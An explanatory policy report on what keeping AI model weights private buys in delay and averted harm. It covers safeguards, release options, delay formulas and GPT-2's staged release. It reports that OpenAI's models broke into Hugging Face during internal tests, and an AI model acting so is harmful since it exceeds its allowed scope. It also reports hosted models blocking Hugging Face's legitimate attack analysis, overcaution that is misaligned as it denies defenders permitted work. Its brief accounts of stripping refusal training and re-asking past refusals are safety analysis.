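# What withholding AI model weights buys in delay and harm reduction

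## What does a developer withhold when it keeps a model's weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its developer. Some developers publish the weights. Others keep them on their own servers or a cloud company's, and let people use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). In October 2026 the top eight language models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard all had private weights, and downloadable models were a few months behind, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

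Developers have cited safety as one reason for keeping weights private since 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. Anthropic also cited safety in April 2026 when it let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers who restrict access hope that dangerous abilities will spread later and under supervision. Developers, governments and the many companies that build on downloadable models disagree about how long the delay lasts and whether it prevents harm or only postpones it.

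### Weights and what it takes to run them

A language model turns text into numbers, combines those numbers with a very large set of stored ones through multiplication and addition, and turns the result into a prediction of the next fragment of text. The stored numbers are called weights. They start out random, and the developer trains the model by feeding it vast quantities of text and adjusting the weights slightly each time a prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up roughly 1.56 terabytes and fit on an ordinary backup disk.

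A model is *open-weight* if anyone can download its weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the stricter label "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. The difference matters little for misuse, because a person can run or alter a model using its weights and a fairly short program, without the original training data.

Hardware is the harder requirement. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI runs, for a production deployment of Kimi K3, according to Northflank, which sells infrastructure for such deployments. Few individuals own that much hardware, and *Beyond Release* (2025) draws a general distinction between publishing a component and giving people the means to use it. The obstacle is mostly money, though. Anyone with a budget can rent the chips, and a single patient user needs far fewer of them than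 a company serving thousands of customers.

### What a holder of the weights can do

With *hosted access*, the user sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer without having access to the weights. The developer can therefore intervene between request and answer, and many of its measures against misuse depend on this.

These measures, called *safeguards*, sit partly around the model and partly inside it. Those around it are programs that screen requests and answers, logs that staff search for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans. Anyone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave these out, a step that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls trivial. The safeguard inside the model is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it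 declines such requests by itself. Because refusal training only changes the weights, further training can reverse it. Someone who has the weights can *fine-tune* the model, that is, train it further, on examples of compliance until the refusals fade. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to switch off their safeguards, and according to the same paper, enough fine-tuning on enough data will do this to any model.

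Sometimes even that much effort is unnecessary. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking exercises. The model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Removing a subject from the training text is a safeguard that holds up better after a model is downloaded, because the model never learns the subject and the holder has no suppressed knowledge to recover. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this considerably reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, in which it did not work. It seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for dispositions such as the tendency to refuse. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking,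 because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A holder can also teach the model the missing subject with new training data, at some expense. No current method withstands every form of tampering, according to a preprint that MIT Technology Review described.

Hosted models are also vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get past their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one crowd-sourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But the developer of a hosted model can find an attack in its logs, patch the weakness and close the account, whereas a bypass that works on downloaded weights keeps working.

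A developer that keeps the weights also withholds only part of the ability to retrain the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the API, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards. But the customer's training data then passes through the developer's machines, where staff can inspect it and refuse the job. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model without the developer's approval.

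According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers of open-weight models cannot monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Anyone running the weights can also easily leave out the marks that a hosted service can add to AI-generated content. The lack of monitoring is a large part of the appeal for legitimate users, whose data does not go back to the developer.

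The last difference is that releasing weights is permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but anyone with a copy of the faulty one could have kept using it for as long as they liked.

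### The range of release choices

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, argued that each step towards openness makes outside auditing and research easier but makes risks harder to control. Five choices are enough for the question of delay.

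| Release choice | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | The developer's own staff | The developer | Gopher, a DeepMind language model |
| Vetted access | Organisations the developer has approved, on hosted servers | The developer | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
| Public hosted access | Anyone with an account | The developer | Claude 4 |
| Staged release | A circle that widens by model size, user group or date | The developer at first, often everyone at the end | GPT-2 (2019) |
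| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | DeepSeek R1 |

The table combines Solaiman's hosted and API levels because the developer can supervise both. It also combines the downloadable and fully open levels because the weights have been released in both. *Vetted access* has no level of its own on the gradient because Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice from what they get. A developer could also restrict a download to approved people, but this is a weak barrier because researchers share files with colleagues out of the developer's sight. Vetting works best when the weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can also revoke access.

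*Staged release* is a schedule for widening access in steps, and it can cover any part of the range from closed to fully open. Between steps, the developer watches how people use the model, which is useful only if the developer is prepared to stop. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that malicious use of a mid-sized GPT-2 could change its plan to publish the largest. The schedule can also fail for reasons outside the developer's control. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

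At the other end, a model with "no deployment" can still be running inside the company. OpenAI attributed a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 to a combination of its models, which Fortune (2026) reported included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. Keeping a model from the public reduces misuse by outsiders, but it does much less to limit what the model does during the developer's own tests.

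### Private weights and a withheld model

A developer that keeps its weights private may still sell access to the model to anyone with a credit card. The public can then use the model's abilities from the first day, under safeguards, but does not control the model. A developer that offers no public access withholds the abilities too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists four levels of access, from no outside use to fine-tuning through an API, and notes that people often call all four "closed", which blurs the difference between these two cases.

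The delay depends on whether the developer withholds the whole model or only its weights. If it withholds the whole model, the public waits until another company offers an equal one, even if only as a hosted service. If it sells hosted access but keeps the weights, the only people who wait are those who want the ability without supervision. Their wait ends when an equal open-weight model appears, or earlier if they find a reliable way past the safeguards.

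Selling access to a model may also shorten the time other developers need to catch up, because they can use its answers for *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. If Amodei is right about the size of the effect, public hosted access reduces the lead that private weights are supposed to protect.

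Arguments about withholding often mix evidence about withholding a model's weights with evidence about withholding all access to it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported Amodei's argument that nobody can revoke or update weights after release, and added that the argument "got a live test" when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI said those were its own private models, running in its own tests, so the incident has little bearing on whether anyone can recall downloaded weights. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that after 2019 the industry stopped withholding models and chose to secure them before release, and it cites both the GPT-3 API and Meta's downloadable LLaMA models as examples. The same safety training would offer less protection in LLaMA's case, because users could remove it from the downloaded models.

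Confusing private weights with restricted access can favour either side. Criminals' use of a public chatbot is evidence against the idea that private weights prevent misuse, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if the company had sold no access. When approved organisations fix a software flaw with a model that nobody else can use, the benefit comes from vetted access, so a company that sells its model to everyone cannot cite that fix as a benefit of private weights.

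### The opposed claims

Supporters of withholding weights claim that it gives defenders time and lets the developer see and stop misuse. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Amodei argues that developers find it very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban on open weights.

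Critics answer that equally capable models arrive within months and that people misuse hosted models anyway. To support the first claim, they can quote Amodei himself, who said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a rival model. On the second claim, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) warns that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The letter adds that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability, which open weights would give them.

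Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. The letter's more than 270 signatories include chipmakers and cloud companies that profit when customers run models themselves. OpenAI also signed it. Two days before the letter's date, Axios had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

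The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. The signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The length of the delay isn't the main dispute either. In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking tests, which supporters can call a window and critics can call "within months". The value of a few months depends on how fast defenders can use them. A software company can often fix a known flaw in days or weeks, but Amodei himself says that defence against an engineered virus takes years even in the best case. A lag of a few months in biology would therefore postpone the danger without giving anyone time to finish preparing.

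The claim about visible misuse depends on other evidence about how often and how soon developers catch abuse of their hosted models, and whether the people they ban go elsewhere. It applies mainly to public hosted access, since criminals have few accounts to abuse when only approved organisations can use a model.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot examine the model directly, and users depend on a supplier that can change or retire it. It can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the July attack with hosted models, which blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Its staff instead analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines.

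## How can the delay and the harm averted be calculated?

Estimating the benefit of withholding weights requires working out how long the delay lasts, then comparing the harm during and after it with the harm that would have followed an immediate release. Finding the numbers is much harder than doing the arithmetic, which takes a few lines.

### When the delay ends

The clock starts on the day the developer could have published the weights. It stops at the earliest of three events: another developer releases matching weights, someone leaks or steals the withheld ones, or the developer publishes them. If M, L and R are the months until each event, the delay D is

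D = min(M, L, R)

A thief who keeps the weights private ends the delay only for the thief.

The delay ends when the first of the three routes succeeds, so the average delay is shorter than the average wait for even the quickest route. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies, Commey (2026) assumes that each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, which allows the rates to be added. In an invented example with two routes, a match takes six months on average and a leak takes two years. The monthly rates are 1/6 and 1/24, which add up to 5/24, so the average delay is 4.8 months. The possibility of a leak therefore shortens the average delay by 1.2 months. Adding the rates works only if the routes are independent, which they may not be, since a cheaper training method could speed up every rival at once.

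The delay also differs between groups. A state agency may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital's security team probably can't. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. A year into the restriction, such an adversary has about a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender about 50%. If both groups found the ability equally useful, publishing the weights at that point would help defenders more, because they are more likely to still need them. The reverse would be true if defenders found substitutes faster. Opportunistic criminals have few other routes to the ability, so withholding delays them longest.

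### A worked example

Let O be the monthly harm with open weights and C the monthly harm with controlled access, whether hosted or vetted. The harm averted during the delay is D × (O − C). A second term covers the lasting benefit. If defenders use the delay to fix a share s of the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited, they lower the harm afterwards too, for the F months in which those weaknesses would otherwise have stayed open:

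harm averted = D × (O − C) + s × O × F

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the delay is five months, open weights would lead to 100 incidents a month, hosted access leads to 40, and defenders fix 30% of the weaknesses. Suppose also that the fixes make a difference for a year after the delay ends. Withholding averts 5 × 60 = 300 incidents during the delay. In the following year, there are 70 incidents a month instead of 100, so the fixes avert another 12 × 30 = 360.

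| Case (invented numbers) | Averted during the delay | Averted in the year after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 360 | 660 |
| Hosted misuse is 90 a month | 50 | 360 | 410 |
| Delay of one month, 30% still fixed | 60 | 360 | 420 |
| Delay of one month, 6% fixed | 60 | 72 | 132 |
| Nothing fixed | 300 | 0 | 300 |

If hosted misuse is 90 a month, keeping the weights private prevents little harm during the delay, and nearly all the benefit comes from the fixes. If there are also no fixes, the total harm averted falls to 50. The table has two rows for a one-month delay because defenders with a fifth of the time will probably fix less. At a constant pace, they would fix 6%.

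The second term is easy to overstate. It assumes that fixing 30% of the weaknesses stops 30% of the incidents, although attackers can switch to the flaws that remain. The share should also include only the fixes that defenders made because of their head start, since they would have had the model after an immediate release too. If they would then have fixed 20% of the weaknesses in the same five months, the head start accounts for only the other 10%, and the lasting benefit drops from 360 incidents to 120.

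### Harm postponed and harm prevented

Whether the 300 incidents averted during the delay are prevented or only postponed depends on what eventually ends the danger. Setting the fixes aside, suppose the danger ends 17 months from now whatever the developer does, because companies will have replaced the vulnerable software by then. A five-month delay cuts the exposed period from 17 months to 12, and the 300 incidents never happen.

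Suppose instead that the danger ends a year after attackers get the ability, because organisations start protecting themselves only when the attacks begin. The five-month delay then moves the year of exposure back without shortening it. Withholding postpones that year's 1,200 incidents without preventing any, and another 200 occur through hosted access during the delay. If 30% of weaknesses are fixed, the year of exposure brings 840 incidents. Adding the 200 from hosted access gives 1,040, which is 160 fewer than with immediate release. With the same inputs, the net reduction was 660 when the danger ended on a fixed date.

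*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares an unused delay to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than mRNA vaccines and few vulnerable elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

The *preparation window* is the part of the delay that defenders can use for fixes. Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) studied a similar problem in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, which models how long a software vendor should have to patch a flaw before the public hears of it. They noted that the deadline affects how fast the vendor works, so a longer window doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more fixes.

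Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time. Chosen defenders get the model first, and their head start counts only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With deployment rate μ, adversaries' substitution rate λ and a window of τ years, the chance is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time. Extending the window indefinitely barely helps, because adversaries are eight times as fast, which limits the chance of success to one in nine. If defenders need about five months and adversaries just over a year, as in Commey's baseline, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time.

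For software, the slow step is often installing the patch. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial control systems applied patches monthly or more often. Publishing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw. According to figures IAPS cites, the average time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Until customers install the patch, they remain exposed to a flaw that more attackers now know about. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* also found that recent models have sped up the discovery of flaws without speeding up their repair.

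The share fixed also depends on who gets early access. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that a delay helps only if early access extends beyond the large companies that could already afford to protect themselves.

### Why the ability spreads, and how society can use the time

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why other developers usually match a withheld model eventually. As hardware gets cheaper and training methods get more performance from each computation, any given level of performance costs less each year (the *access effect*). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also buys more performance each year (the *performance effect*), so the biggest spenders move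 ahead while others reach the level those spenders had before.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of three developers with fixed budgets, none of whom can at first train a model with some dangerous ability. As costs fall, the largest investor can do so first, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual. By then the largest investor has a much stronger model, which it may be able to use for defence, such as finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period".

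Their argument for defence weakens if performance reaches a ceiling, because followers then catch up and the leader's advantage shrinks. Some fields may also favour the attacker however large the leader's advantage is. For example, even a very capable protein-prediction model may not be enough to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. The access effect describes people who train their own models. Once any well-funded company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, nobody else has to wait for training costs to fall, so a forecast of M has to cover what companies choose to release as well as what they can build.

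The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that, with the same fall in costs, rules meant to keep a fixed ability scarce, such as help with engineering smallpox, have to cover more people every year. Rules aimed at the most advanced models can instead concentrate on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. Toner compares the spread of a fixed ability to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She concludes that indefinite restriction would be intrusive and ineffective, and proposes using the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time for society to prepare for an ability it knows is coming.

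The buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous ability, which may be well before any developer has weights to withhold. Better forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and a later open release can lengthen it by ending it later. Toner supports both, and calls the existing habit of releasing open equivalents months or years later "valuable". Her position is closer to that of withholding's supporters than her title suggests. She also admits that a buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make already published models much better at hacking. Such a technique would end the delay on those models without any new release.

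*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders could do with the time. It traces harm along a chain in which a developer builds an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Withholding weights limits the spread, while *adaptation* covers everything society can do further down the chain. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. In the paper's terms, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance) and train staff to recognise such emails (defence). If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the company's servers make the stolen material less useful (remedy).

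The formula's "share fixed" is only a rough measure of this. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts and defence reduces the number that succeed, but remedy reduces the damage from each success, which a count of incidents doesn't measure. For biological threats, where there is no patch to install, stockpiled protective equipment and faster vaccine production may be most of what a window can make possible. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society time for such measures, but they point out that anti-smoking measures took decades after the harm was widely understood. They describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. A window of a few months may be too short to complete this cycle once.

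### Marginal harm

The difference O − C is the *marginal harm* of open weights, meaning the harm they add to what people could already cause with hosted models and older tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) presents a six-step test for claims about marginal harm.

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
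3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Show what open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats and got opposite results. Attackers already had free tools for automatically finding software flaws, and defenders could run the same tools first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for this, and they doubted that a hosted service could reliably spot misuse, since a request to find a flaw looks much the same from an attacker as from the software's owner. They judged the marginal risk to be low. For sexual images of people made without their consent, open models added a new capability. Users could train them to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop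 or phone, and there were already victims. The researchers found a considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences.

The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024, when models were far weaker at the task. Its sixth step is still useful because it lists the assumptions behind the judgement. One was that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and another was that improving models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence.

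Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They considered those studies insufficient to show that open weights increase the risk, but didn't call them wrong. Someone who claims that open weights add no risk also has to measure harm with and without them, and a lack of reported cases is weak evidence when nobody can monitor the users.

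Estimates of the delay and harm averted depend heavily on the baseline. An open-weight model may add a lot compared with a web search but little compared with a hosted model that has poor safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, for its gpt-oss release, compared the model with open-weight and closed models that were already available, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. That is the right comparison for deciding whether one more release matters, but the baseline rises with every model published. If ten releases in a row each raise monthly harm by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%.

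*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this build-up and reports that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The same effect can also weaken safeguards. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety policies let them lower their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

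Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk alone can't settle whether to release a model, because their test leaves out the benefits of openness and the drawbacks of not releasing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release timing, subtracts the drawbacks of delay from the benefit to defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon describe some of these drawbacks: useful applications arrive later, and a few organisations have tools that others lack.

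### If nobody has measured the harm

The main objection to this calculation is that it depends on O and C, and nobody observes either. Users of downloaded weights leave no logs with the developer, and hosted services can count only the misuse they detect. A developer either releases a given model or withholds it, so one of the two rates is always hypothetical. Casper and colleagues regard the added risk of open weights as unclear, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the time adversaries need to find a substitute and the harm done by attackers who could act only after a public release. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* similarly criticizes the April 2026 calls to restrict open models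 for turning "too many general unknowns" into one broad policy.

Upper and lower limits still rule out some estimates. In the invented example, a five-month delay can't avert more than 500 incidents while it lasts, even if controlled access leads to no misuse at all. If hosted misuse is between 40 and 90 incidents a month and the share fixed is between zero and 30%, the total averted is between 50 and 660. Even a range that wide can be enough for a decision. Suppose withholding harms society as much as 200 incidents would, through lost research and weaker defences, and the share fixed is zero. Withholding is then worthwhile only if hosted misuse is below 60 incidents a month. People who disagree about everything else can at least look for evidence on that number.

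This works only if the limits rest on evidence. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of them. Narrowing the ranges of the assumptions cut that share to 7.7%, and widening them raised it to 32.3%, so if an analyst guesses the limits, the answer is largely a guess too. The direction of the effects is more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Controlled access did worse when sophisticated adversaries could find substitutes quickly.

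Even the lower limit of 50 assumes that open weights cause at least as much harm as hosted access. If open weights help defenders more than attackers, O is smaller than C and the first term is negative.

Rare catastrophes need a separate calculation, since one attack with an engineered pathogen could outweigh every incident in the table. In that calculation, O and C are monthly probabilities of an attack. If withholding lowered the probability from 0.1% to 0.04% a month (also invented figures), a five-month delay would lower the total chance of an attack by about 0.3 percentage points. The limits on those probabilities have to come from judgement and from tests of what the models can do, because there are no past attacks of this kind to count.

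## How long did earlier withheld models go unmatched?

Outsiders took from four months to about two years to match the best-known models that developers withheld between 2019 and 2024. The time depended on how much the model cost to train, how much its developer had published about it, and whether anyone able to replicate it wanted to release their version freely. GPT-2 is the best-documented case because OpenAI treated the withholding as an experiment and reported on it while it was under way.

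### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, describes a model that could continue a prompt in coherent prose for a page or more, though not reliably. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It could do poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

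OpenAI listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. An academic survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), later described the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

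Opinions were divided from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people might misuse the models they release. EFF, a digital rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but criticised how OpenAI had handled the decision and pointed to the risks of hinting at dangers without backing the hints up.

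In May OpenAI replaced its one-off decision with a staged release and published a larger version. It later published two more, the second of which was the full model.

| Date (2019) | Weights in the published version | Share of full size | Readers' credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
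| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that partnered with OpenAI to study the unreleased model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise its output after the model was fine-tuned.

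The partners confirmed some of the original fears. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury team fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. These results concern what a determined user could do with the model and are not evidence that anyone outside a laboratory had tried.

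OpenAI published the 355-million-weight version partly because many others could already train something similar. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet no one had published a model of the full size. Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large model, as had a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which had built a similar text generator called Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own generator. The chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model on GPT-2's design with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as the original. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, also describes a student in Munich who had replicated the model and chose not to publish it.

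### The Brown University copy

That restraint ended the same month, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling, published the weights of a full-size copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* how they replaced each of the three things OpenAI had kept back.

The students adapted Grover's published code, changing its training objective to match GPT-2's and keeping most of the settings. OpenAI had described its training data as web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, so the students collected such links from a Reddit archive, extracted the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. They also left out Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it. They trained the model on cloud computing worth about $50,000, which Google supplied through a research programme.

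The copy and the original had similar perplexity on most of the test texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so the two models had learned the language about equally well. Their news articles still might not have fooled the same number of readers, and nobody repeated the Cornell survey with the copy before OpenAI published the original.

The students argued that many interested people could have done the same, and that models of this kind were the best available tools for recognising machine-written text. Their dataset became more popular than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports nearly 500,000 downloads of the dataset a month.

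### What the delay on GPT-2 achieved

OpenAI published the full model in November, nine months after announcing it, but the delay had ended in August, when the Brown copy came out. In the formula above, a match (M) took six months and the developer's own release (R) took nine, so the delay was about six months.

OpenAI said it was releasing the full model partly because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the half-size version, which anyone could already download. It also said that other developers had released larger models since August, and that publishing the weights would help researchers build detectors. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found discussions of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. It added that it couldn't know of every threat, and that motivated people could replicate a model even if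 it wasn't released.

Withholding GPT-2 probably didn't avert much harm. Criminals had had access to a version half the size since August and one a quarter of the size since May, and OpenAI hadn't seen them misuse either. If they had little use for a model whose articles scored 6.72 for credibility, they were unlikely to want one whose articles scored 6.91. OpenAI wouldn't have detected quiet misuse, so some harm may have gone unrecorded, but there is no sign of the flood of fake news that the announcement suggested.

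The nine months gave people time to prepare, but they produced more research than protection. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for use on its own. If a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, a website with a million human-written posts would get 50,000 false alarms.

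Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's results partly support this, since detectors became more accurate when trained on the output of larger models. But the company had published a large set of samples from all four model sizes in May, so outside researchers could work on detection without the weights.

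In the same article, Chip Huyen, an Nvidia engineer, said the staged release was not very useful in this case "because the work is very easily replicable", but that it might be valuable as a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, similarly argued that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't include a claim that the staged release prevented anything.

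### Later matches

Similar disputes over what counts as a match arose in five later cases. These included DALL-E 2, which generates images from descriptions; AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them; and OpenAI's o1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Withheld model | Access in the meantime | Match | Months | Basis for calling it a match |
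|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Smaller versions; research partners | OpenGPT-2, Brown students, August 2019 | 6 | Similar perplexity on most texts |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | API | OPT-175B, Meta, May 2022 | 23 | Average accuracy about 2% lower on 14 language tests |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Invited users at first | Stable Diffusion, Stability AI, August 2022 | 4 | Users' comparisons of the images |
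| GPT-4, March 2023 | Paid app and API | Llama 3.1 405B, Meta, July 2024 | 16 | General capability tests |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Free server with limits on use | Chai-1, September 2024; Boltz-1, November 2024 | 4 and 6 | Accuracy of predicted structures |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Paid app and API | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | Mathematics and reasoning tests, but later tests disagree |

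In four of the six cases, the first match came within six months. The two long intervals were for GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were very expensive to train when they came out. The sample is small and not random. People remember these cases partly because somebody matched the model, and the table can't include models that nobody tried to copy or that their developers never mentioned.

The intervals also start at the public announcement, although the developer has the model earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of several generations of models, notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Measured from the end of training, Meta took about 23 months to match GPT-4, rather than 16. Some of the 218 days went into tests and further training that any careful developer would do before publishing, so the delay by this report's definition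 lies between the two figures.

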